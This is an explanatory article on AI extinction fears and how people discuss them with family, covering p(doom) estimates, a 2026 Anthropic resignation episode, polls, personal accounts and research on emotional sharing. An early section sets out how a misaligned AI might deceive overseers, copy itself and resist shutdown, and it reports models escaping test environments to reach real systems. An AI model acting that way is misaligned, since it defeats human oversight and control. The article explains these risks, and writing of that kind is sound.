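# Talking to family about AI extinction: emotional costs, strained relationships and how to raise the subject

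## What is the fear of AI extinction, and why does it now come up at home?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Some people who build AI systems and several well-known academics take it seriously, while others in the field consider it remote. For years the debate took place mostly among researchers and on specialist internet forums, but in September 2026 it reached a very large audience within days. Anyone who comes to believe the risk is real must decide whether to tell partners, parents, children and friends. The conversation can go badly for both the speaker, who raises the fear, and the listener, who hears it.

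### How AI could cause extinction

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* divides the feared routes to extinction into two groups. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Misuse is easier to picture. AI could give a small group the expertise to design a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack that cripples a country's essential infrastructure.

The argument about lost control begins with AI that is good enough at research to help build better AI. Each version speeds up work on the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, until the result is superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human being. Developers have no dependable way to give such a system exactly the aims they intend, and the research that looks for one is called alignment. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would have reason to deceive its overseers,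 copy itself to other machines and resist a shutdown, since people might otherwise stop it. It could then kill people with the same weapons a human attacker would use. It would do so because they stood in its way or because its aims left no room for them, not out of hatred.

A sceptic can reject any of these steps. Self-improvement might stall, the AI's aims might turn out good enough, or people might keep a working off switch. The argument also doesn't describe today's chatbots. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as judging that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control; for that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight. But there are some early signs of such behaviour. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026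 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those incidents are much more relevant to whether an AI could escape its controls than to whether it would go on to kill anyone.

### What p(doom) means

People in the field often sum up their view of the risk as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, and Elon Musk has said about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, says 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks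 AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. Some mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which a person could survive. Many of the figures also come without a date, and nobody can check them against past cases because there are none. Hinton is far more worried than LeCun but agrees with him on this point, and told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is guessing from a gut feeling.

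That makes p(doom) a poor number to raise with family without explanation. Axios notes that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear a safety figure, and nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. A speaker who means "I cannot rule this out" may be heard as saying "engineers have measured this", and the two can then argue about a number they understand differently.

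### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months and at OpenAI before that, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and said senior figures choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

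Evan Hubinger's reply was harder to dismiss as a grievance than the resignation letter, because he still led alignment science at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior employees tended to be more concerned. NDTV reported that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about the superintelligence that self-improvement might produce.

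The audience grew very quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million views on X after about a day and a half, and by the afternoon of 10 September Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, put the total above 150 million. One person can account for many views, but earlier warnings drew far fewer. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, over much the same complaint, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million in two days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* ("doomer" is a label, often mocking, for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely).

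Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than his predecessors. By September most Americans already opposed new data centres near their homes, so the warning reached people who had other reasons to distrust the industry. Lichtenberg also uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so a frightened person can't tell from 150 million views whether the warning about AI is true.

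Many people suspected that the warnings were advertising. A company that calls its product a danger to the species also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from a first sale of shares that could value it at $2 trillion. Critics added that both companies stood to gain from regulation that would suit the firms already in the lead. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Hubinger, still on the staff, could not offer the same defence, but announcing that his employer has no plan would be an odd way for a safety lead to promote it. Marketing may explain why a company tolerates such talk, but it does not explain why people with nothing to sell say the same, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the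 risk.

A better reason for caution is that confident warnings have failed before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. A relative who remembers such predictions has some reason to doubt the next one, though a missed date is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

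### What the public is afraid of

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI extinction in several ways, and the share who sound worried ranges from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. YouGov (2026) repeated a question it first asked in 2023. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a poll that Android Central reported each used different wording.

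| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | The same | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026, registered voters | How likely is it that humanity goes extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Android Central's report | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
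| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The table does not show that Coxon's post caused the result in the last row. Only YouGov asked the same question twice, its result did not change in three years, and both of its polls came before September. Quinnipiac polled after the post but set a lower bar, since something can threaten survival without ending it. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because a person may be concerned that the outcome is likely or that it would be terrible, however unlikely.

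In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. By subtraction, about 2% both expected extinction and treated AI as a leading issue. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, suggests that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. A speaker who prepares to overcome disbelief may therefore find that the listener agrees but changes the subject.

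Most fear of AI is about things other than extinction. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, while 63% were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 47% about less face-to-face contact, 45% about lost jobs and 39% about help to criminals. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% think AI will weaken the bonds between people. Even where the harm is violent, Quinnipiac found that more people worry about humans using AI against humanity (52%) than about AI agents acting alone (33%).

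Headlines often treat these fears as one. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) covered Chapman University's annual fear survey with the claim that Americans fear AI more than a loved one's cancer. The AI fears that ranked third and seventh in the survey were about damage to politics and the economy. A fear about AI had already outranked illness in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025), in which 49.2% feared AI replacing people at work and 41.2% feared becoming seriously ill.

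One person can have several fears about AI at once. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). He then brought up the film *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI went. A relative who responded only to the *Terminator* remark would have missed his main worry, which was losing his job.

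The polls conflict on which generation is more afraid. In the AP's poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. In YouGov's, 53% of people aged 65 and over chose "concerned" to describe their feelings about advances in AI, against 39% of those under 30. Families therefore can't tell from age which member will be anxious.

### Three situations at home

Talk about AI extinction reaches families in at least three ways, and advice that suits one can do harm in another.

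People who work on AI risk sometimes tell their relatives about it. They have usually had years to get used to the idea and spend their days among colleagues who share it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts a manager who uses AI for searches and better emails with an Anthropic employee who watches unreleased systems improve and spends evenings discussing whether they will cure cancer or destroy humankind. At a family dinner, those two would have very different experiences of AI before anyone mentioned a probability of extinction. People who work on AI risk want their families to understand, and perhaps to act or plan differently. Their families may well ask why they keep working in AI if the danger is real.

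Someone newly frightened by AI may turn to a partner or friend for comfort, with no case to argue, and may know no more about the subject than the listener. Forlini wrote that posts like Coxon's leave the public unsettled and unsure what to do next, and therapists have begun to report clients who are anxious about AI. A careful rebuttal of the argument that AI could cause extinction might help a frightened person or might feel like a brush-off, and a careful defence of it could frighten them more.

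Children often raise the subject themselves. They may have heard about it in a video or from a classmate, and they ask at a moment the parent did not choose. The parent has to judge what the child already believes and how much information would help a child of that age, sometimes while hiding their own fear. Parents have described to CNN how they handle these conversations.

### What kinds of evidence exist

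There appear to be no studies of family conversations about AI extinction. The related evidence comes from four sources, which are useful for different purposes.

The surveys above measure how many people report a worry, but not how strongly they feel it, whether they have told their family, or what happened if they did. All of them are American.

First-person accounts are the most direct evidence about these conversations. One honest account can show that a parent might cry or a friend might laugh, but not how often that happens. People who publish such accounts are unlikely to be typical, since those whose conversations were dull have little to write about. An account by the speaker also leaves out the listener's version.

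Therapists see fear closely and over months, but they see only people who sought help, and they usually hear from only one person in a marriage or friendship.

Psychologists have studied how children pick up fears, how couples argue and how people respond to warnings about the climate or nuclear war. Some of this work uses experiments, which can separate cause from coincidence in a way that memoirs can't. Its weakness here is that it deals with fears that differ from the fear of AI extinction. Climate scientists agree on far more than AI researchers do, and nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities, whereas AI extinction rests on an argument about systems that nobody has built yet. Sometimes the person warning about these systems is also helping to build them. A finding about climate fear may still apply to AI, but anyone who applies it needs to explain why.

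## What do people report after telling family and friends?

Nearly everything known about these conversations comes from people who wrote about their own, most of whom work on AI risk or want to. A therapist's descriptions of clients and one small survey add a little. Open arguments are rare in the first-hand accounts. Listeners disbelieve the speaker, offer comfort, worry about the speaker, or show polite interest and change the subject. They are usually kind, but many speakers still feel lonely afterward.

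### Deciding to speak

In April 2026, Rosenfeld told his family and friends in *A personal letter on transformative AI* that AI might soon change the world beyond recognition, and that he was worried about how it could go. He helps run the global catastrophic risks work at Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety projects. He had worked on AI for two years, but the prospect had begun to feel real to him only in the months before the letter. A visit home for Passover convinced him that he had to say something.

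He covers lost jobs, engineered pandemics, the seizure of power by a few people, and AI that escapes human control, which he calls the most "sci-fi" risk. He concedes early on that his views "are not mainstream". He is referring to the view that AI could automate nearly everything and transform civilisation within a few years, which is a broader claim than extinction. He recalls his own long scepticism, guesses that humanity will more likely than not avoid the worst outcomes, and admits that he may one day cringe at how wrong he was. These admissions let a relative doubt the argument without calling him a fool. A letter also lets the reader stop, reread and answer later, in private.

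He wrote the letter partly because he felt lonely. It felt strange to hold such views and keep them from people he cared about, and in the last paragraph he says that writing has helped. His family could not yet have replied, so his relief did not depend on their reaction. Coefficient Giving published the letter about six weeks later to encourage similar conversations, which it has an obvious interest in doing because it funds work on AI risk.

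Others who share the fear keep quiet. One parent in the same circles, who dreads that a young son will not live to adulthood, says that there is no social script for the subject, that strong feeling sounds extreme while calm sounds callous, and that opening up to someone who doesn't understand is alienating. Above all, the parent is horrified by extinction and does not want to think about it or upset anyone else. Silence also has harmful effects, though experiments on hiding emotion measure them better than memoirs do.

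### Disbelief

One American had been studying AI safety for less than a year when the subject began to crowd out ordinary conversation with friends and family. Their explanations sounded like an Arnold Schwarzenegger film. Listeners looked interested, then concerned, then convinced that none of it could be true, and finally afraid for the speaker. In response, the speaker softened the words, changed the subject, or made milder remarks about AI that matched what people had heard on television. The speaker felt guilty, because they had meant to preserve something and now felt part of the problem. The listeners lost out too, because they had reacted to a muddled first attempt and may never have heard a better one.

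In *How to explain AI risk EA concepts to family and friends*, a computer science student recounts a conversation with their mother, who asked why the student wanted to do a PhD. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) The student said it was to help others, perhaps by reducing existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. When she asked what would happen if AI did not have good goals, the student said it might kill everyone. She replied "Whoa!", and to the student's relief they moved on.

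The student blames their own explanation, and is partly right. The mother asked sensible questions and got half-sentences, most of them hedged and each more alarming than the last. Within about a minute, a chat about a degree had led to her learning that her child feared the end of humanity. Someone who replied to the student guessed that a direct explanation excites about 20% of people and frightens the other 80%, and suggested telling relatives only that one does research on safe and fair AI. This would spare a parent some fear, but a parent who later learned the rest might feel deceived.

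Some disbelief is well considered. One person who tried to persuade a philosophy professor found him open-minded and full of objections. They never settled the hardest ones, such as whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. (If they do, a very intelligent AI might discover them and behave well.) The professor took the risk somewhat seriously, but after years of hearing strange theories from students and colleagues, he wasn't especially alarmed. Another person in the same discussion assumed that most people who deny the risk have a hidden emotional motive. Someone who believes that has little reason to listen to objections, and a relative will probably notice.

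### Reassurance

A friend who wants to help may offer comfort without discussing the argument. A coach who works with people in AI safety keeps hearing that raising the subject means either giving a twenty-minute lecture or being told immediately that somebody must have it under control. The coach calls the problem "epistemic asymmetry", meaning that friends, whether or not they agree, lack the background that the person seeking support has, and so can't see why a particular piece of news is upsetting.

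While someone whose marriage is ending can explain the trouble in a sentence, someone frightened because an AI system broke out of a test environment may first have to explain what a test environment is. By the end of that explanation, the listener is tired and the speaker has not been comforted. The coach concludes that these people need support from someone who already knows the field, but admits to a professional interest in that conclusion because the coach knows the field. The coach also knows of no study on the point, and suspects that people who have already chosen to talk about their anxiety are a skewed sample.

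Therapists can also misjudge fear of AI. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023), a psychotherapist gives the example of Bella, an anxious person whose therapist treats this fear as irrational. She grows more anxious and feels that even her therapist doesn't understand her. This writer, too, offers to treat readers who recognise themselves.

Spencer Greenberg, who co-wrote a book on psychological techniques, described the same failure in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that steers people towards problems such as AI risk. A common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy asks a worried person to weigh the evidence for and against the worry. It works well for someone who takes an unanswered text to mean that a friend no longer likes them. Someone who has weighed the evidence on AI for months, and found it frightening, gains nothing from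 being asked to do so again. The exercise may still suit a person whose fear began last week with a viral post.

Reassuring someone about AI can also unsettle the person doing it. In TechRadar's *I tried to reassure a friend about AI at a party*, technology journalist Lance Ulanoff describes an old high-school friend, who works in banking, asking him when AI would take over and whether people might come to love robots. Ulanoff usually calms people by breaking a technology down into parts they can grasp. This time he talked for half an hour without persuading her that jobs were safe or that nobody would love a machine. He found that he had stopped believing some of his own answers, and he left rattled. They hardly discussed extinction, so a conversation about everyone dying could well be harder on the person offering comfort.

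### Worry about the speaker

A Swedish academic who often speaks in public about AI risk has described being annoyed by his friends' kindness. When a friend asks what he has been doing lately, he answers honestly, describing a grave danger and little progress against it. The friend becomes kinder as the account gets bleaker. The academic knows his annoyance sounds bad, but it comes from wanting to discuss the danger with a friend who doesn't think it is real and is trying to help with his state of mind instead. For much the same reason, he once agreed to join a panel only if the organisers changed "fears" in its title to "risks".

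He has tried three responses and is happy with none of them. Moving to a lighter subject keeps the evening pleasant but wastes a chance to discuss something he thinks he should raise whenever he can. If he ignores the sympathy and talks about what governments and researchers might do, the friend, who sees no problem to solve, asks about China, Trump and market forces. These questions are fair but extremely hard, so friends who are only playing devil's advocate can win the argument and conclude that he has no plan and is wasting people's time. His third response is to say outright that they are talking past each other, because he is describing a threat to everyone while the friend is talking about how it affects his mind. He then adds that the friend faces the same threat and has as much reason as he does to work on the problem. At least one conversation became unpleasant at that point.

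That appeal to being in the same boat works only if both people believe they are in danger, and the friend doesn't. The academic recognizes this, and he explained the friend's side in a reply to readers, one of whom had compared his efforts with evangelism. He imagined a deeply religious person who feared that a sibling would burn in hell for a same-sex relationship and wanted advice that took hell for granted. He said he would find it very hard to answer without condescending, so he doesn't much blame friends who condescend to him.

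A listener who doesn't believe in the danger sees only that a friend is unhappy, and sincerely offers sympathy. This irritates the speaker, who hears it as a judgment that something is wrong with them. Yet the same sympathy might be what a newly frightened person wants. Greenberg thinks speakers should look for it, since a friend who rejects every claim about AI can still care that someone finds the subject disturbing. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, was less sure, and guessed that some of her friends and family would find her hard to relate to and think her "kind of insane".

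### Polite interest

The psychotherapist who sketched Bella also portrays Chang, a machine learning scientist with nobody nearby to talk to about AI safety. When Chang brings up alignment at his aunt's birthday party, his relatives are a bit curious but don't care very much, and he feels they just don't get it.

Perhaps they did get it. In an exchange with a reader, the psychotherapist admitted to treating global warming the same way, agreeing that it is important but doing little to fight it. The many voters in The Argument's poll who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher seem to treat AI the same way.

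The American who had softened the story for friends feels lonely because their sense of time no longer matches their friends'. The friends plan European holidays and summers in New England, which the writer calls completely reasonable ways to spend a life, while the writer spends almost every free hour on AI papers, podcasts and policy news. When the writer tries to explain the change, people respond warmly but have no idea what it feels like. Conversations the writer used to love now mean less. This affects the friends even if they believe nothing the writer says about AI, because the writer cares less about their news. The writer isn't sure the feeling is justified, since it might come from reading too much by people who are already convinced.

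Some people who raise the subject want an emotional response that few dinner guests could give. One, who admits to ruining a recent Greek Easter, thinks people should cry when they hear that AI video models are improving. Relatives who show no distress may still have fully understood what they were told.

### Conversations that went well

One person's parents, both 65, had dismissed AI risk for more than five years. Then they read the chapter on it in *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's future, and thirteen pages convinced them both. Like Rosenfeld's family, they could read at their own pace and did not have to concede anything to their child in person. The only source for this account is the child, who was recommending the chapter to others at the time.

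Family members can be supportive without fully agreeing. One activist who campaigns for a pause in AI development has a partner who listens to the latest news and supports the campaigning while continuing her doctorate in mathematics education. The partner seems to accept the arguments but says she is agnostic about anything as large as extinction. When the activist worries aloud about sounding crazy, the partner replies that it sounds like constructivism, a theory of learning from her own field. The activist is grateful for the support and hasn't pushed her to do more.

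The parent who feared for a young son was comforted when a friend said that AI should, on average, lengthen the boy's life, because a good outcome could lengthen it by so much. Bella's therapist did not offer this kind of reassurance. The friend had taken into account the chance that everyone dies, so the parent could accept the comfort without first having to defend the fear.

People with no background in technology may also be easier to talk to than speakers expect. One reader of the psychotherapist's post was pleasantly surprised by how receptive such people were when the subject came up naturally and was discussed in down-to-earth terms.

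The only numbers on whether talking helps come from a survey by Greenberg's team of people who work on AI risk, animal welfare and similar causes. The team asked what had helped most with the psychological strain of the work. Respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family about the issues were especially likely to say that what they tried had helped. But people choose whom to confide in, so those who talked to their families may have had unusually sympathetic ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to someone who has so far kept quiet for good reason.

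### The listener's side

Family and friends who hear these fears seldom write about the conversations, and when they do, they often describe a related fear rather than fear of extinction. In *Depressed*, an anonymous post on a forum for users of the FreeBSD operating system, someone who seems to be young complains about a father who is certain that "the robots are going to take over". The father puts every question he hears to ChatGPT and presses his child to avoid any career or hobby that a machine could replace. The child no longer enjoys being around him. The father's prediction concerns work more than survival, but the post shows how a parent who is sure about the future can start telling others how to live, a problem that people who raise these fears rarely mention.

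In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, newspaper columnist Steinberg describes a woman on his street in a Chicago suburb who had confided how worried she was, and another household that was storing freeze-dried food. He asked Google's chatbot Gemini how AI would kill everyone and joked about the answers. Humour lets a listener stay with the subject without having to believe in it or argue against it. A worried neighbour who read the column might have felt relieved, or might have regretted saying anything. Tangle's essay *Raised By a Doomer* (2026) gives the rarer perspective of someone who grew up hearing such fears.

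### Who writes these accounts

People who write about these conversations are unusually committed. Most have arranged a career or much of their free time around AI risk, so a relative's indifference to the subject is also indifference to their life's work. A nurse or an accountant with the same fear might not have minded. These writers also tend to publish where readers share their beliefs. The Swedish academic asked for comments preferably from people who already accept the risk, because sympathy from anyone else would reproduce the friction he was writing about. His request is understandable, but it discouraged comments from people who could have told him how such conversations feel to the friend being told.

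It is hard to say which way all this skews the picture. People seldom write up dull conversations, but they may also keep quiet about one that ended a friendship or a marriage, because it is too painful or private or because the other person might read the account. Typical conversations could therefore be easier than the published accounts suggest, and the worst could be worse than any described there.

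Greenberg's survey is inconclusive. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged about 25 to 45. Of those who responded, 32% were troubled by loneliness or isolation, and 28% had relationship difficulties connected to their work. Therapists had told Rodriguez that their clients feel cut off because friends and family think they are alarmist, weird, or members of a cult. But when respondents described their difficulties in their own words, only about 13% mentioned loneliness or relationships. Trouble switching off after work was far more common, at 68%, and can strain a household whether or not AI extinction is a concern.

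Nobody seems to have published both people's accounts of the same conversation. Ulanoff's column in TechRadar comes closest, because he overheard his friend talking about its effect on her. As the party wound down, she told another guest that he had made her feel better about AI, but when the guest asked whether he really had, she laughed and said no.

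## Does talking about the fear relieve it or spread it between adults?

Ulanoff's friend gave two different answers about whether talking had helped, and psychologists find similarly mixed results in experiments on other kinds of distress. People who talk about an upsetting experience usually feel closer to the listener and say the conversation helped, yet the experience often upsets them as much as before. Talking helps more when the listener also offers a different way of seeing the experience. It can also pass fear to the listener, and two people who return to the same worry every night may keep each other anxious.

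None of these experiments concerned AI. Most used disturbing films or painful memories, which are about past events, whereas people who fear AI extinction fear something that may never happen.

### Feeling better without recovering

The Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé has spent decades studying what he calls the social sharing of emotion, the habit of telling other people about an emotional event. Nearly everyone does it, usually on the same day and then again with several people. Zech, Rimé and Nils (2004) report in *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* that 89% of 1,024 laypeople agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief.

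Studies by Rimé's group did not support the belief that talking about a bad experience makes it less upsetting. In one, 278 psychology students each interviewed two volunteers who had a recent bad experience they had not got over. Some volunteers talked about that experience, some about a different emotional event, some about trivial things, and some did not talk at all. Three days later, the experience troubled every group less, by about the same amount. Yet those who had talked about something emotional rated the session as more useful, more comforting and more of a relief. Rimé's group also compared memories that people had shared with memories they had kept secret, and found the two equally upsetting. So someone who has never told their family about their fear of AI is probably not building up distress that only talking can relieve.

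According to Rimé, people who retell an event usually interpret it as they did the first time, so they feel the same emotion again. A kind listener soothes them for a while, and they mistake the comfort for recovery. To recover, they have to change something about how they understand the event.

Other research suggests that talking can help. The review *Controlling unwanted memories* describes an experiment in which people who told an unpleasant memory to a responsive listener found it less intense, both immediately and a week later. People who told the same kind of story aloud with no listener did not, so the listener's response seems to matter more than the telling.

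### What the listener can do

Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested this with 89 pairs, mostly close friends but also some partners and siblings. One person in each pair watched a film of just under ten minutes about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. They then talked for five to ten minutes with the other, a psychology student who had not seen the film.

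The researchers told some students to show empathy and the others to stay emotionally neutral. Half of each group also offered a more hopeful view of the film, which psychologists call reframing. They pointed out that such footage had led to tougher laws and to trials, and that people also do a great deal of good. The other half gave no opinion. Two days later, the viewers watched the film again.

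| Listener's response | Upset straight after talking (1–10) | Upset two days later (1–10) | Closeness straight after (1–7) | Loneliness straight after (20–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and reframing | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 29.8 |
| Empathy only | 7.6 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 31.5 |
| Reframing only | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 35.1 |
| Neither | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 35.1 |

Only reframing made a lasting difference. On the second viewing, people whose listener had reframed the film averaged 5.7 for upset, against 7.1 for everyone else, a medium-sized effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. Empathy made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but also more upset straight afterward, and all three effects had faded two days later. In a later review, Rimé says that reframing makes speakers lonelier, but there was no sign of that in this experiment. A listener can therefore offer both empathy and reframing.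 Each group had only about 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Reframing is harder with AI. The students could point to good things that had already happened, but nobody can do that for a future catastrophe. A listener needs to say something true that also changes how the danger looks, as the friend did by telling a frightened parent that AI should, on average, lengthen their son's life.

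Nils and Rimé did not test dismissal, since their coldest listeners were neutral. Zech and colleagues cite other research in which critical or unsupportive friends and relatives added to people's distress. But disagreement helped in an earlier experiment that Nils and Rimé describe. People whose listener challenged their view of a disturbing film recovered better than people who did not talk at all, while people whose listener simply supported them recovered no better than those who did not talk.

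Suppose Maya tells her brother that she has hardly slept since reading that AI could kill everyone by 2030. The first of the three responses might be, "People have been saying that for years. Somebody will sort it out." She would learn that he doesn't want to discuss it, and would have no new reason to feel safe. The second might be, "That sounds horrible. I'm glad you told me." She would probably feel less alone, but she might lie awake again that night. In the third, he could offer the same sympathy, let her finish, and then add, "Even Geoffrey Hinton, who is scared of this, thinks we'll probably survive. You don't have to work out the odds at two in the morning. Is there anything you'd like to do about it at the weekend?" He would be giving her an accurate fact and a smaller problem to think about, without telling her that the danger is imaginary.

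Nils and Rimé suggest comforting first and reframing later, because people who have just had a shock tend to cling to their first view of it, but they did not test this. Many listeners never get to the reframing. Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues (2019) report in *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* that listeners consistently assume the speaker mainly wants empathy. Some speakers don't, like the Swedish academic whose friends' kindness annoyed him. A listener who is unsure can ask if the speaker wants to talk about whether the danger is real or about how they have been feeling.

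### Hiding the fear

Hiding distress can affect the other person too, even when saying nothing seems kinder than frightening them. The closest experiments concern expressive suppression, which means hiding the outward signs of an emotion while still feeling it. *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression* (Butler, Egloff and colleagues, 2003) reports two experiments in which pairs of women who had never met discussed an upsetting topic. In the first, one woman in each pair hid her emotions, behaved naturally, or tried to think about the topic in a way that made it less upsetting. Only hiding disrupted the conversation, and it also made the other woman's blood pressure rise more. In the second, hiding made the woman who did it feel worse, and blood pressure rose in both women. They also had less rapport and were less likely to form a friendship.

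The effect of hiding feelings on the body is less certain than its effect on conversation. The textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* describes a similar experiment that Butler published in 2014, in which some women tried to behave so that a partner "does not know that you're feeling anything at all". This time the researchers found no physiological differences between the groups. *Smiling won't make you feel better* describes another experiment, which paired men and women who did not know each other and found that people thought partners who hid their feelings were poor communicators.

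A meta-analysis described in *Psychological Resilience* found that hiding an emotion greatly changes what other people see but has no consistent effect on how bad a person feels. *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007) found that hiding emotions did less social harm among people who held more Asian values, so a reserved family may not mind if someone hides their fear.

In these experiments, the women were already discussing something upsetting when one of them hid her reaction. The findings therefore apply better to someone who discusses AI with a blank face, or who says "nothing" when his wife asks what is wrong, than to a man who spends dinner talking about the garden, even if he thought about AI on the way home. They do not show that everyone should tell their family about AI. A wife knows her husband's usual manner, so she may notice more than a stranger would. All the pairs were adults,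 so the results can't show what a child notices when a parent hides stress.

A speaker can also take a middle course between hiding all fear and showing all of it. In Butler's first experiment, women who tried to see the topic differently did not disrupt the conversation. A speaker can say "I'm worried about this" in an ordinary voice without hiding anything important.

### How fear passes to the listener

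Emotional contagion is psychologists' term for picking up another person's emotion. Rimé and colleagues report that people who hear about an emotional event feel emotion themselves, and then often tell someone else. If a woman confides her fear of AI to her sister, the sister may tell her own husband and frighten him too.

The closeness that speakers value comes partly from the same emotional contagion that can spread fear. Rimé and colleagues describe how the speaker stirs an emotion in the listener, the listener's reaction affects the speaker, and both come to feel in tune with each other. A listener who felt nothing would not catch the fear, but the speaker would probably feel less close to them.

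Calm can spread as well. In Butler's 2014 experiment, some women were told to look on the bright side while they discussed a war film. They felt better than women in the other groups, and so did their partners, who had no instructions. A speaker who has come to terms with the fear may therefore frighten a listener less than someone who read the news an hour ago, even if both say the same thing.

Besides catching a friend's fear, a listener may come to believe the argument behind it. A caught mood may pass by the next morning, but someone who now thinks AI could kill their children still has a reason to be afraid after the friend leaves. Studies of social sharing mostly measure reactions to events that are over, so they provide little evidence about how long fear based on such a belief lasts.

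### Returning to the same worry

Amanda Rose, an American psychologist, studied friends who talk about problems so much that the talk itself may do harm. She calls this co-rumination. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* quotes her definition of it as "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic relationship" (one between two people). The friends go over the same trouble, speculate about it, encourage each other to say more and dwell on how bad it feels. Research on adolescents has found that those who do this more have closer friendships but also more anxiety and depression.

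The pattern in adults is similar but weaker. Denson, Moulds and Grisham surveyed 495 people in the UK aged 18 to 87 for *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* (2026). Those who co-ruminated more tended to be happier with their relationships (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match) and slightly more anxious (0.16). They were no more depressed, although earlier research had found a link with depression that was stronger in adults than in adolescents. Co-rumination accounted for less than 3% of the differences in anxiety between people. Anxiety may also lead to co-rumination, since anxious people have more reason to talk about their problems.

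AI gives people a lot to co-ruminate about. Companies release new models every few weeks, and each release gives a worried couple a reason to reopen a subject that neither of them can settle. Denson and colleagues name climate activist groups as one setting where co-rumination might occur, and it seems just as likely in groups of people worried about AI.

This complicates the coach's advice to seek support from someone who knows the field, because that person may be just as frightened. Rimé and colleagues cite a study in which people at risk of post-traumatic stress disorder developed more of it after confiding in others at similar risk. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* similarly found that, among pairs of friends who already had more depressive symptoms, support went along with a further rise in symptoms. A well-informed friend who is calm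 about AI may be a better choice than one who is also frightened.

Isolated people may be an exception. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, followed 526 adolescents averaging 14 years old. Among the more socially anxious, social anxiety was less strongly linked to later depression in those who went over their problems with online friends. Someone with nobody to talk to at home might be better off talking to other worried people on a forum than to no one.

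Couples and friends can still discuss the subject. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, a paper about teenage girls, explains that dwelling on problems together worsens mood most when neither friend tries to move on to a distraction or a solution. Two adults could spend twenty minutes on the latest news, decide whether it changes their plans, and then watch a film.

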